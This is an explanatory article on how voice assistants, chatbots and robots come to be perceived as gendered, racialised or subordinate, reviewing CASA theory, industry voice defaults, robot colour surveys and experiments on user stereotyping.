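# How Humanlike Service AI Reproduces Social Hierarchies: Gender, Race and Rank in Assistants and Robots

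## What does it mean for a machine to have a gender, a race or a rank?

A service agent is a deployed AI system or robot that carries out tasks for users on request, such as a voice assistant, a customer-service chatbot, an AI coworker or a hotel robot. Companies often give these products human features such as a voice, a first name, a face or a skin-like colour. People may interpret these features as they would in a person, as signs that the agent is female or male, Black or white, a superior or a servant. Researchers in psychology, communication and robotics have studied these reactions since the early 1990s. Critics go further, arguing that service agents reproduce existing social hierarchies.

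In *Identical AI assistants, unequal pay* (Boran, 2026), office workers in virtual-reality headsets worked with an assistant that looked and sounded like either a man, Johan, or a woman, Johanna. They then divided a small sum of money between themselves and the assistant. On average, they gave Johanna less than Johan, although the same OpenAI language model ran both. The software had no gender, but participants attributed one to it from the assistant's clothes, voice and name, which differed between Johan and Johanna.

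Calling a machine female describes how someone designed it and how users perceive it. The two can differ, since a designer may aim for a neutral voice that most listeners hear as a man's. A social cue is any feature, such as pitch, name, body shape, skin tone or dialect, from which people infer a social category. Embodiment is an agent's humanlike form, whether a physical body, an on-screen avatar or only a voice and a name. The default is the voice or appearance a product has until the user changes it.

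Race works in much the same way. Racialisation is the process by which people come to see a robot or agent as belonging to a human racial group. Rank is a little different because it describes an agent's position relative to somebody else. A subordinate-coded agent has a role, manner or persona that marks it as ranking below the user. Every service agent takes requests, so subordinate coding is a matter of degree. A chatbot that introduces itself as a tax adviser and one that introduces itself as a maid may both do as they are told, but only the maid persona implies that the user is in charge.

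### How little it takes

A written label can be enough to make people treat a machine as gendered. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) had 402 people play an online game against partners identified only by an icon and a line of text, which gave the partner's gender and whether it was a human or an AI bot. Participants saw no face, heard no voice and had no conversation with their partners, but they still cooperated more often with bots labelled "female" than with bots labelled "male".

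A robot's surface colour can also affect which jobs people choose it for. For *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (2026), He, Zhang and Barfield took the dominant skin tones from photographs in a standard set of faces and applied them to drawings of robots, leaving pose, lighting and material unchanged. Participants then picked a robot for each of several jobs. They leaned towards lighter robots for a hospital and for home tutoring, and accepted darker ones more readily on a building site or a sports field. A general preference for some colours would not explain this difference between jobs. Pale surfaces may look clinical, though the researchers tried to limit matching of that kind by showing the workplaces in muted colours. Silver and teal robots, included for comparison, were popular for every job, so many participants chose a robot without a human skin tone when they had the option.

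A machine's manner is enough to give it a rank. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995, *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*) ran an experiment with 48 people in which they gave computers a dominant or a submissive personality, using what they called a minimal set of cues. They concluded that people respond to such personalities as they would to similar human personalities. As for voice pitch, Nass and Moon (2000, *Machines and Mindlessness*) reviewed early experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers.

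People easily assign a machine to a category, but the category may have little effect on how they respond to it. In two meta-analyses of social robots, Xu (2023) found that social cues had small effects overall on users' trust and on their sense of being with someone, though facial and movement cues had medium to large effects. A robot that turns its head may therefore draw a stronger social response than one that only has a name.

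### Three theories behind the experiments

Most of this research starts from a theory called Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines without believing that the machines are human. Reeves and Nass (1996) put the claim in its strongest form in *The Media Equation*, writing that everyone responds to media as they respond to real life, and that thinking about it does not make it stop. They argued that for nearly all of human history only living creatures, mostly other people, gave off rich social signals, so human brains never needed to evolve a separate way of handling praise or a voice from something that is not alive.

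CASA differs from anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to a machine or designing one to invite this. In CASA's terms, anthropomorphism is a conscious belief that takes effort. A user who says "it's only a program" has denied that belief but may still be polite to the program.

The founding experiment, published in 1994, was about politeness. A computer tutored participants, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some participants rated the tutor on that same computer, others on an identical machine in the next room. People soften their criticism when the person they are judging asks for it, and the participants seemed to do the same here. They gave an average of 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one, though each group had only ten people. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the procedure with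 132 participants, and both groups gave an average of 5.7.

This is a serious problem for the strong version, which does not allow for the effect to fade with habit or experience. Heyselaar suspects that people react socially to machines only while the machines are new to them. Heyselaar also suggests that participants now assume computers share data, so they may have been polite in both rooms. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence about a talking assistant, because its machine had no voice or face and never referred to itself as "I". *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* gives two reasons to expect that CASA still applies to chatbots. They are still an emerging technology, and they send richer social signals than a desktop computer could. The same paper describes a revision of the theory in which people stop borrowing their habits from human conversation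 and learn separate ones for dealing with media.

If people merely carry human stereotypes over to unfamiliar machines, the stereotyping could fade as the machines become ordinary. If they instead learn habits specific to machines, they could also learn that an assistant is something that has a woman's voice and takes orders, and familiarity would then strengthen the stereotyping. Replications on desktop computers cannot settle which happens.

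CASA explains why people might apply stereotypes to machines, but not which stereotypes they apply. To explain that, researchers use two theories about people. The first, social role theory, holds that stereotypes arise from seeing who does which job. Someone who mostly meets women as nurses and carers comes to think of women as caring, and then finds it natural that women do the caring. The theory implies that the same cue in a service agent should matter differently in different jobs, which He and colleagues set out to test. It also suggests that machines could influence people's stereotypes in turn. Female-voiced helpers in millions of kitchens would add to people's examples of who does the helping if people count machines as examples, which is an empirical question.

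According to the stereotype content model, people judge groups on warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can do what they intend), and a group can rate high on one and low on the other. A stereotype therefore need not be hostile. Users who find a female-voiced assistant charming but would rather not trust it with a contract have stereotyped it, even though they like it. Marketing researchers have applied both dimensions to service agents, and Miederer (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, sets out the argument that a humanlike appearance strengthens both perceptions. Many experiments on gendered or racialised machines accordingly ask participants to rate how warm and competent the agent seems.

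### Four claims inside one charge

The statement that service AI "reproduces hierarchy" runs together at least four claims:

1. Designs copy human hierarchies, for example by giving helpers women's voices and experts men's.
2. Users stereotype the machines. The weakest form of this is stereotype activation, in which a cue brings beliefs about a social group to mind whether or not the person endorses them.
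3. Users treat the machines accordingly, in what they pay them, how far they trust them or how they speak to them.
4. All this feeds back on people. Spillover is a change in how people treat other people that is caused by interacting with a machine.

None of the claims in this list implies the next. For example, a company can give its scheduling bot a secretary's name and manner, and users may still think of it as a calendar with a text box.

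People can think less of a machine than of a person and still treat the two alike in some ways. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with either a machine or a human who performed equally well. People judged the machines less competent (a gap of 0.46 in Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations) and less likeable (0.35). Yet they relied on them just as much when something was at stake (0.02), and their strategic choices in economic games did not differ significantly (0.09). They were, however, clearly less generous and helpful towards machines (0.65), for instance when they had money to share. Because the review compares machines with people, not female machines with male ones, it doesn't show whether gender stereotypes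 affect people's behaviour towards machines as well as their judgements.

The least secure step in the argument is the claim that how people treat machines feeds back into how they treat each other. A man who cheats a female-labelled bot in a game may do so because it is a bot, and still deal fairly with the women he works with. Bazazi and colleagues mention that gender stereotypes might carry over from human partners to machine partners or the reverse, but they measured only how participants treated their on-screen partner in the game.

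A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is false. A child in a courteous household, where nobody ever insults the smart speaker, might still learn from it that helpers are women. Some critics need only the claim about design, because they object to an expressive harm, a wrong that lies in the message a design conveys about a group, whatever behaviour it causes. Their objection would hold even if an experiment found that users treat Johan and Johanna identically.

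### What each kind of study can show

In a vignette study, participants read a description or look at pictures, then say what they think or would do. Researchers can vary a single cue while keeping everything else the same, and can recruit hundreds of people cheaply. He and colleagues collected 1,684 choices from 421 participants in their first experiment. They defend the method by arguing that picking a robot for a job resembles a buyer's decision. But no participant had to work with the robot afterwards, and people may respond differently to imagined encounters than to real ones. A review by Zhou and colleagues found that people held machines much less responsible than humans for outcomes in online studies with imagined interactions, but the gap was not significant in laboratory studies with live ones. Because all the imagined interactions were online and all the live ones were in the laboratory,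 it is unclear whether the setting or the type of interaction made the difference.

Economic games measure choices that have consequences, rather than opinions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain more by defecting against a partner who cooperates. Bazazi and colleagues also asked participants what they expected their partner to do, which distinguished two motives for defecting that the choices alone would not reveal. Participants who defected expecting defection did not trust their partner, while those who expected cooperation were exploiting their partner. Participants cooperated about equally often with humans (52%) and with AI (49%), but exploitation accounted for 29.5% of defections against humans and 40.6% against AI. The weakness of these games is that they differ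 from ordinary use. People rarely compete against a customer-service bot for payoffs, and it is not obvious what a fair share is for something that cannot spend money.

Reaction-time tasks are designed to measure associations that people will not or cannot report. In a shooter task, for example, participants must quickly decide whether a figure is armed and whether to shoot it, and researchers compare speed and errors across figures of different colours, including robots. Such tasks suit the study of stereotype activation because participants have little time to adjust their responses to seem acceptable. They provide little evidence of whether participants endorse a stereotype, and even less of how someone who responds a few milliseconds more slowly to one robot would treat it over a working day.

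Conversation logs, the stored records of what users typed or said, show real users pursuing their own purposes, and they include insults that few people would produce in front of an experimenter. But they usually lack random assignment. If a female-voiced assistant gets more abuse than a male-voiced one, the voice may be the cause, or the two products may attract different users or fail at different tasks. Logs also end when the user closes the app, so on their own they cannot show spillover.

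When an outcome is a yes or a no, researchers often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome in one condition divided by its odds in another. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the game that Bazazi and colleagues ran, participants cooperated with female-labelled AI 55.0% of the time and with male-labelled AI 40.3% of the time. The odds are 55.0/45.0, or 1.22, and 40.3/59.7, or 0.68, so the odds ratio is about 1.8. Cooperation was only 36% more likely with female-labelled AI, not 80%, because the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.36. The two measures nearly agree for rare outcomes, but for common ones the odds ratio can be much larger. A rise from 80% to 90% gives an odds ratio of 2.25, although the ratio of the probabilities is only 1.125. Some papers report the natural logarithm of the odds ratio instead, which is 0.59 for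 the cooperation game. On that scale, zero means no difference and a negative number means lower odds.

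## Which voices and bodies do deployed assistants and robots have, and why?

Critics of service AI usually start from the claim that companies give their assistants women's voices. This was nearly true in the industry's first years. At the end of 2026, it is still true of Amazon's Alexa but no longer true of Siri, and it is not true of ChatGPT.

### Default voices from 2011 to 2021

When Apple introduced Siri in October 2011, the voice was female in the United States, Australia and Germany but male in Britain and France, as Engadget's *Why is Siri female (in the US at least)?* (2011) noted. Microsoft's Cortana and Amazon's Alexa followed in 2014 and Google Assistant in 2016, all with female voices. Later accounts often omit the British and French exceptions. For example, GearBrain's *Apple’s Siri voice assistant is no longer female by default (or male)* describes all four assistants as originally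 female.

Google was the first to give up a fixed default voice, at least in some countries. According to 9to5Google's *Google adds new Assistant voice option for nine languages* (2019), Assistant began with a single voice, "Holly", then gained a male voice in 2017 and eight more voices in 2018. Google named them after colours because it did not want to label them. In September 2019 it added a second voice in nine countries. *New voices for your Google Assistant in nine countries* (Ward, 2019) explained that new users there would have an equal chance of getting the "red" or the "orange" voice. The colour names did little to hide the voices' gender, and two years later Google told users that they could think of red as "traditionally female sounding" and orange as traditionally male, though it also said that Assistant had no particular gender.

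Because voices are assigned at random, switching rates could test whether users prefer a female voice. If they do, those who start with orange should switch more often than those who start with red. Ward says only that many people change voices, and gives no figures for either direction.

Apple went further on 26 April 2021, when it announced that with iOS 14.5 Siri "no longer has a default voice" and users choose one when they set up a device (Apple, 2021). The company also added two English voices and presented the changes as part of its commitment to diversity and inclusion. It did not mention the complaint that female assistants make women look servile. TechRadar's *iOS 14.5 gets rid of Siri's default voice* noted that Siri had until then still defaulted to a male voice in some countries. According to GearBrain, Alexa still came only with a female voice in early 2021.

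### What users can choose now

Siri still lets users choose its voice. MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026) reported seven American and four British voices in the August test version of Apple's current phone software, with sliders for pace and expressivity. One Siri voice is gender-neutral. Blakemore (2024), in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?*, reported that a member of the LGBTQ+ community recorded it.

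ChatGPT also has users choose a voice before their first spoken conversation on a phone. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* describes the nine standard voices by temperament, such as "easygoing and versatile" for Arbor and "savvy and relaxed" for Sol, and doesn't mention gender. Google's Gemini app had ten voices in early 2026 and described them by pitch and energy, with four "deeper", three "mid-range" and three "higher". Google then replaced two of the voices and deleted the descriptions, according to Li's *New Gemini Live voices rolling out, Android widget gets Neural Expressive icons*. Google's search app, by contrast, has two feminine and two masculine voices, with the feminine "Cosmo" as the default, according to Make Tech Easier.

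Amazon has changed least. Alexa+, the version of Alexa that runs on generative AI, comes with four feminine and four masculine voices, as Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now lets you customize its personality* reports. The default is female and seems to be the one that Amazon labels "Feminine 1, upbeat", which ArcaMax describes as faster and perkier than the old Alexa. Users who miss the old voice can select an enhanced version of it, which Amazon's *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses* identifies as "Feminine 2, relaxed". Alexa+ users can also pick a manner, such as Brief or Sassy, and combine it with any voice. In announcing these styles, Amazon wrote that they adapt Alexa's tone "without changing her capabilities". A customer who switches to a masculine voice therefore still has an assistant with a woman's name, which its maker calls "her". (Cortana has dropped out of the comparison, since Microsoft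 retired it from Windows in 2023.)

Siri and ChatGPT have no default voice in the ordinary sense, so it is now too broad to say that AI assistants "almost always default to female", as Ramona Vijeyarasa, a law professor at the University of Technology Sydney, wrote on the UTS website in January 2026. Her description fits the market of about 2016. Offering a choice may not change what people hear, however. If most people choose a female voice when Apple asks them, most iPhones will sound much as they did before 2021. Measuring how far the change has reached would require figures on users' choices.

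### Preference, warmth and intelligibility

Companies have seldom explained their choice of voice in detail. The clearest statement comes from a Microsoft spokeswoman, who told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that a female voice was "the stronger choice" for a "helpful, supportive, trustworthy assistant". Blakemore, who quotes this, found other companies less forthcoming, though UNESCO's 2019 report records a general industry claim that customers trust and prefer women's voices.

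When Siri appeared, journalists took the preference argument mostly from Clifford Nass, one of the founders of the CASA theory. Nass said that it is much easier to find a female voice that everyone likes than a male one, and that human brains develop to like female voices, starting in the womb. But in the study he cited, fetuses reacted to their own mother's voice and not to the voices of other women, according to a CNN column reposted in ip-tip's *Why Siri sounds like a lady* (2011). A response to one familiar person does not support a general liking for female voices and, if anything, counts against it.

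Surveys of adults support the companies better. IUPUI's *Alexa, Siri, Cortana* reports that Karl MacDorman's team at Indiana University found that both women and men said they preferred female synthetic voices, which they described as "warmer". Blakemore cites a 2020 survey in which most men and most women wanted a female voice on their smart speaker, and a more recent study in which participants trusted a female voice more for advice about medication. In the 2020 survey, however, a local accent also did much to make a voice credible, whatever its gender.

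The preference also varies with the setting. BMW recalled a female-voiced navigation system in Germany in the late 1990s after a flood of calls from customers, as Slashdot's *Why Computer Voices Are Mostly Female* recounts from the same CNN column. Yet Apple gave Germans a female Siri in 2011, possibly because a navigation system gives instructions while Siri follows them. Two decisions by different companies more than ten years apart are weak evidence for that explanation. Apple's male voices for Britain and France are also hard to reconcile with a preference that every human brain shares.

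If customers do prefer female voices, that would explain why a company picks one, but the design could still copy a hierarchy. Warmth is part of the common stereotype of women, so a company that gives its helper a woman's voice because customers find women warm is following the stereotype, whether or not anyone at the company believes it. The company also does not have to make the majority's preference the default, because it can add one screen that asks each user to choose.

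The third reason, intelligibility, goes back to the Second World War. By some accounts, air forces used women's voices in cockpits because they stood out among the male pilots. If so, the advantage came from contrast with the other voices on the radio, and a woman's voice would not have it in a kitchen where other women are talking.

### Operators and secretaries

The same CNN column offers a historical explanation. Telephone operators were traditionally women, so callers grew used to getting help from a woman they could not see. WNYC's *It's A Girl! The New iPhone Speaks* noted that when Siri arrived, most in-car navigation systems, voicemail prompts and directory-assistance greetings already had female voices, as did "Julie", the automated reservation agent of the American railway Amtrak.

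The operator is a model for the assistant's voice, but the secretary is a closer model for its work. Blakemore observes that assistants schedule appointments, handle correspondence and send reminders, tasks that people overwhelmingly associate with women, both in offices and at home. A smart speaker also resembles a domestic servant, since it takes spoken orders from everyone in the house.

This pattern could arise without any designer intending to keep women in a subordinate role. Someone choosing a voice for reminders will tend to pick the kind they are used to hearing give them. The historical account is also consistent with the survey results, since people may say they prefer a woman's voice for this work because they have mostly heard women do it. A survey can't be used to distinguish that habit from an innate preference. But history doesn't explain everything. Britain and France also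 staffed their telephone exchanges largely with women, yet Apple gave both countries a male Siri.

### Voices for sale

Many companies that build service agents do not record their own voices. They can take one from a commercial catalogue, which has its own mix of female and male voices. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (Ross, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined the library of ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech. In 2025 the company's website sorted "emotional" voices into categories, and "seductive" and "sultry" were among the top three. Nearly all the voices in them were recognisably female and had women's names, such as Natasha.

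ElevenLabs has since made these categories less prominent, and those such as "flirty", "attractive" and "submissive" now typically hold two male and two female personas, with titles like "The midnight enchantress" and "The velvet rogue". Each persona comes with a written prompt that customers can edit. The researchers compared the most popular female and male persona in three of the flirtatious categories. All three female prompts specified a "breathy" voice and two a "honeyed" one, while the male prompts described voices as "smooth" and "like aged whiskey". Three of the six personas had a French or "Mediterranean" accent, whereas the voices that ElevenLabs advertised for informative uses had neutral or professional American accents.

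The recordings also differed in pitch. The flirtatious male voices averaged 70 hertz, compared with 111 hertz for the informative male voices, while the flirtatious and informative female voices averaged 205 and 211 hertz. These averages are only rough because there were so few voices, but they suggest that the system makes male voices sound sexy by making them much deeper, and female voices by some other means, probably breath and sighs. The male and female personas are therefore equal in number but not equivalent, and listeners in the same study more often chose submissive words for the female voices.

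ElevenLabs markets these voices for video games and films, so their presence in a catalogue does not show that any bank or hotel uses them. They are still relevant to defaults, because people who phone a company's automated agent usually can't choose its voice and hear whichever one the company picked.

### The colour of robots

The best evidence of what kinds of robot bodies exist is the Anthropomorphic Robot Database (ABOT). *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) describes it as a collection of 251 photographs of real robots, each scored from 0 to 100 for how human it looks. The domestic robot HSR scores about 10, while Nadine, which the computer scientist Nadia Magnenat Thalmann modelled on herself, scores 97.

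The philosopher Robert Sparrow used the database to count colours. Sparrow (2019), in *Robotics has a race problem*, left out every robot that scored 24 or lower, which gave a sample of 125:

| Surface | Robots |
|---|---|
| Entirely white | 61 |
| Almost entirely white, with a small splash of another colour | 21 |
| Mostly white, with a significant part in another colour | 8 |
| Mostly silver | 16 |
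| Mostly blue, red, green, yellow or another bright colour | 14 |
| Mostly grey | 2 |
| Mostly black or brown | 3 |

Sparrow concluded that people would probably see between 66% and 72% of these robots as racially White. The lower figure matches the first two rows of the table, and the higher one adds the third. Most of the machines were research prototypes, and Sparrow argued that the share was higher among robots on sale, because Pepper and Nao, then the two most popular humanoid social robots, are both white. The 2019 count predates the humanoids that Unitree now sells to consumers and the Figure AI humanoids working on BMW's assembly lines.

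Researchers can easily count robots by colour from photographs, but perceived gender is harder to judge unless a robot is very humanlike, such as Nadine, which has a woman's face and hair. For a plastic torso with a visor, researchers have to ask people what they see. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022), a review, cites a study by Perugia and colleagues that addressed this question for the robots in ABOT. Sparrow's count covers only surface colour, so it cannot replace their ratings.

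One objection to reading white plastic as racially White is that designers may choose it simply to make a robot look futuristic, since films and advertisements have long shown the future as clean, white and metallic. Sparrow replies that a robot has a race if most people who meet it respond to it in racial terms, whatever its designers intended. Sparrow also argues that the futuristic look is itself racial, because it draws on an old association between whiteness and purity, and suggests that glossy white signals Whiteness better than a realistic skin tone would.

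The first reply is sound, but the claim then depends entirely on how people respond to robots, which counting surfaces cannot show. The second makes the claim hard to test, especially as Sparrow allows that silver and gold robots might be White too. Sparrow also points to exceptions. Bina48, a talking head modelled on an African-American woman, appears Black, and engineers in the United Arab Emirates gave their robot Ibn Sina olive skin, a grey beard and a turban. Sparrow infers that White is the default because designers have to do something special to depart from it. But these robots have lifelike faces, which Nao and Pepper lack. They show that a realistic robot can have a race, but not whether a white plastic one does.

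### The labourer and the white future

In an interview for Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?*, Sparrow describes two stories about robots. The older one begins with the word "robot", which Karel Čapek took from *robota*, Czech for forced labour, for his play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920. Čapek's robots are organic beings made to work, and they rise up and kill nearly everyone. Sparrow reads them as an enslaved underclass and the fear of their uprising as a fear of slave revolt, although Čapek did not give them dark skin.

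The second story comes from mid-twentieth-century science fiction. Its European and American writers imagined that the "highest races" would colonise the stars, in a future that was white in both colour and race. Sparrow argues that engineers who grew up with these stories then built the machines they had seen on screen, and calls the resulting database "a wall of white".

The racial part of the first story is debatable as a reading of Čapek, since the play can just as well be about industrial workers, as Sparrow says. The American evidence is more direct. In 1930 Westinghouse built and exhibited the "Rastus robot", which had black rubber skin and caricatured features and played a Black slave or servant. Sparrow cites Simone Browne's argument that Rastus served to assure white factory workers that they would keep their racial privilege even if machines threatened their jobs. The historian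 Abnet, quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily, likewise found that the most common American robot story of the 1920s and 1930s was about white men regaining control over robots "who should be their slaves".

Both accounts can fit the same robot, since one concerns its job and the other its appearance. A white household robot looks like the future in science fiction and does a servant's work. Sparrow therefore sees a dilemma for designers. If they keep building white robots, they leave out people who aren't white, but if they build brown or Black ones, they risk depicting those groups as slaves. Monash University's *Does robotics have a race problem?* describes Sparrow's solution, which is to build robots that people do not see as having a race, perhaps by making them blue or less human in shape.

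### The argument over Optimus

Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus is mostly white, with a black head and black panels. Elon Musk announced it in August 2021, before any prototype existed. At the announcement, a person dressed as the robot danced on stage in a bodysuit that was white from the shoulders down and black from the neck up.

Davi Ottenheimer, a writer on digital ethics, objected in flyingpenguin's *Tesla’s Black-Face Robot* that Tesla had put on a blackface show and was selling a fantasy of slavery. The post cites the dance, the slight build Tesla announced (5 feet 8 inches and 125 pounds) and Musk's promise that physical work would become a choice. It also compares Musk's statement that people would be able to outrun the robot and probably overpower it to shackling a slave. That comparison is strained, because limiting a machine's strength is an ordinary safety measure. Ottenheimer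 concedes that the whole reading could be wrong. Edward Jones-Imhotep, a historian of technology, reached a similar view from archival research on "Black androids", mechanical figures that inventors built from the mid-eighteenth century onwards as racist depictions of Black people. The University of Toronto (2022) quotes Jones-Imhotep as saying that the presentation "obviously evokes minstrelsy and blackface".

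Other scholars interpret Optimus differently. Sparrow, who thinks robotics has a race problem, tends to read the robot as white and suspects Tesla added the black parts so that it could defend the design. Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist who observes people with robots in everyday settings, thinks the preoccupation with race distorts how scholars perceive a robot's colour. Christoph Bartneck, who has run experiments on race and robots, says that "nobody cares about the color of your washing machine" and warns against sensationalism.

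The two sides are partly judging different things. The charge of minstrelsy is a claim about expressive harm, and it rests largely on the 2021 show, in which a costumed performer danced. Sparrow and Obadia are discussing the robot's own appearance. Sparrow agrees that people do not see washing machines as having a race, but Optimus has a head, arms and legs, and Tesla introduced it with a person in costume.

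## Do people stereotype a machine by its voice or body?

People apply gender stereotypes to machines, mostly when judging a machine's character and which jobs it suits. Their ratings of its competence, likeability and trustworthiness depend much less on its gender, and experiments have found mixed results on whether a female voice or face helps or hurts.

### From voices to hair and lips

In the first experiment, Nass, Moon and Green (1997) had 40 people work with talking computers whose only sign of gender was the voice. They tested three gender stereotypes and found all three, although they had not misled anyone about where the voices came from. According to Nass and Moon's later review, one computer taught the participants and another then evaluated its teaching. Participants found the evaluating computer less friendly when it had a female voice, although its comments were the same, and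 they took its praise more seriously when it had a male voice. They also thought a female-voiced tutor taught better about love and relationships, and a male-voiced tutor about technical subjects.

With a sample of only 40 people, a simple comparison between two groups of 20 reaches statistical significance only if the averages differ by about 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect in psychology. When an experiment this small finds all three effects it tested for, either the effects are large or chance helped produce the results. Later, larger studies have mostly found small effects or none, so chance probably played a part.

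Fifteen years later, Friederike Eyssel and Frank Hegel tested whether people stereotype a robot by its face. They gave Flobi, a robot head with exchangeable parts, either short hair and faint lips or long hair and more defined lips. Their 60 students, half of them women according to Gizmodo's *Study shows that robots suffer from sexism*, saw only pictures of it. *How Can I Help You?* reports that the students saw the short-haired robot as more agentic (assertive and independent) and the long-haired one as more communal (warm and caring). They also considered the short-haired robot better suited to repairing technical equipment and the long-haired one to looking after a household. Hair and lips changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

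Later studies have confirmed different parts of this pattern. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* describes two experiments by Bernotat and colleagues, who changed only the waist and shoulders in a drawing of a robot. Participants thought the robot with the narrower waist and shoulders was better suited to stereotypically female tasks, and in one of the experiments they clearly saw it as more communal. Perugia and colleagues projected different faces onto a robot called Furhat and found that the robot's gender affected how agentic it seemed but not how communal.

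The most careful recent test also found stereotyping for only one of two kinds of task. For *The Influence of Gendered Physical Attributes and Personality Traits on Robot Perception*, Grassini and Guidi (2026) registered their hypotheses in advance and showed each of 314 people a picture of either a masculine or a feminine robot. Some participants also read that the robot was decisive and independent, others that it was gentle and kind. Participants then rated the robot's suitability for ten tasks on a seven-point scale. For stereotypically masculine tasks, such as repairing a bike or guarding a home, the masculine robot scored 4.78 and the feminine one 4.29. Participants also rated robots described as gentle less suitable for these tasks than robots described as decisive (4.33 against 4.76). Neither appearance nor personality made a significant difference for stereotypically feminine tasks,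 such as caring for a child.

Participants rated the feminine robot lower than the masculine one for men's work and no higher for women's work. But the pictures differed in more than gender. The masculine robot had broad shoulders, which might reasonably suggest strength to someone choosing a guard, and the feminine one had pink accents.

### How often gender makes a difference

Single experiments are a poor guide here because researchers measure many outcomes and tend to remember the ones that changed. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* therefore counted all the outcomes in 35 papers from 2005 to 2021, which had 3,902 participants in total. Each paper compared at least two genders on the same model of humanoid robot. The robot's gender had an overall effect on 22 of the 132 outcomes, or 17%. If gender never mattered, the usual 5% threshold would still produce six or seven significant results by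 chance, so 22 is more than chance would explain, but most outcomes showed no overall effect.

Most of the effects that fit a stereotype concern communal or agentic traits and suitability for a task. Gender had no overall effect on any of the ten measures of competence, 15 of likeability or eight of acceptance. In the Bernotat experiments, people trusted the female robot more, even when trust meant relying on its ability, which the researchers had expected to favour the male robot. In another experiment, however, people trusted the female robot less.

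This is a problem for the simplest version of the critics' argument, in which people hear a woman's voice and conclude that the machine is less able. It is less of a problem for a version based on the stereotype content model, in which people can think a female machine competent and still consider it the natural choice for housework.

Some of the null results may only mean that the manipulation failed. Thirteen of the 35 papers did not check whether participants perceived the intended gender, and checks in the others sometimes showed that they had not. In one experiment, 73% of participants miscategorised a robot with a muted female voice. Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender*, found the same weakness across research on robots, chatbots and virtual characters. Of 191 papers they assessed in full, they excluded 54 because the researchers had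 varied an agent's gender without measuring how participants perceived it. If half the participants in such a study hear the "female" agent as male, averaging their responses could hide a real stereotype.

### What listeners hear in a synthetic voice

*Gender stereotypes and voice assistants* (2023) is the closest modern counterpart to the 1997 study of talking computers. It reports two online experiments, with 140 and 397 people, in which a voice assistant sounded male, female or ambiguous. The researchers tested whether the voice brought gender stereotypes to mind, and whether this depended on the listener's gender or the topic of conversation. The results were mixed, with signs of a small effect of the voice but no effect of the topic. In 1997, by contrast, listeners had preferred a woman's voice on relationships and a man's on technology. The second 2023 sample was almost ten times as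 large as the 1997 sample, which makes it harder to attribute the weaker result to a lack of data.

Stereotypes might also affect how much personality people hear in a voice. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Guarenti Zangari and colleagues (2026) asked 388 students on a computing course to judge synthetic voices reading the same passage. They made each voice from a recording of one person who had scored very high or very low on extroversion. Each student heard an introvert and an extrovert of the same gender.

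The students could tell the introverted and extroverted female voices apart, but not the male ones. Based on the study's statistics, a random student who heard the extroverted woman first would, about 83% of the time, give a higher extroversion rating than a random student who heard the introverted woman first. For the male voices, the figure is 49%, about what chance would produce.

The experiment used only one voice of each kind, four in all, so it cannot show that people listen for personality in women and not in men. The introverted man also had a noticeable Southern accent, which may have affected his ratings more than his introversion did, and the researchers did not measure whether the voices differed acoustically as intended. The two men had described themselves in more extreme terms than the two women had, so the missing difference between the men is probably due to how these two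 spoke. The experiment needs to be repeated with dozens of voices.

A similar problem affects the clearest recent evidence that people judge male and female voices differently, which comes from Ross and colleagues' study of the flirtatious ElevenLabs voices. They had 120 people in the United States and Canada listen to these voices and some informative ones, and choose three adjectives for each recording from a list of 36. Listeners chose dominant words such as "confident" and "serious", and positive words in general, more often for the male voices, and submissive and sexual words more often for the female ones. They chose negative words about equally often for both.

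The researchers also separated the effect of the voice from that of the script. When the flirtatious voices read the flirtatious lines that ElevenLabs supplied, 57% of the adjectives for the female voices and 46% for the male voices were sexual. When the same voices read a neutral passage, the figures fell to 36% for the female voices and 18% for the male voices. Changing the script therefore reduced the share of sexual adjectives by more than half for the male voices, but by only about a third for the female voices.

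But these listeners may have been describing the voices accurately rather than stereotyping. The prompts for the female voices specified breathiness, and a breathy, sighing voice may well sound "seductive". One listener called a voice "a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy", which is a criticism of whoever designed it. The voices in the experiment spoke the same words but with different delivery, so most of the results are better evidence of how the company designs female voices than of how people hear them.

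The differences between groups of listeners are more informative because everybody heard the same recordings, so the voices alone can't explain them. When the flirtatious female voices read their flirtatious lines, men attracted only to women were more likely than the other groups to choose sexual adjectives for the voices and less likely to choose negative ones.

### When the machine is the boss

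Stereotypes about authority are harder to test with a voice assistant because it has no authority. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2026) tested them by presenting AI as a manager of people. The study put 556 American adults into teams of three to work out which of five cartoon suspects was a robber. Participants were told that a manager would choose the best player, who received an extra 50 pence. The manager was described as a human or an AI, and as female, male or of no stated gender, with a matching picture. There was actually no manager, and the software picked the winner at random.

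Before the game, participants rated male and female managers about equally. Afterwards, winners rated their manager higher and losers rated theirs lower. Winners gave male managers the highest ratings, while losers lowered their ratings most for female AI managers. Among men who lost, the differences between managers were statistically significant for trustworthiness, competence, fairness and willingness to work with such a manager again.

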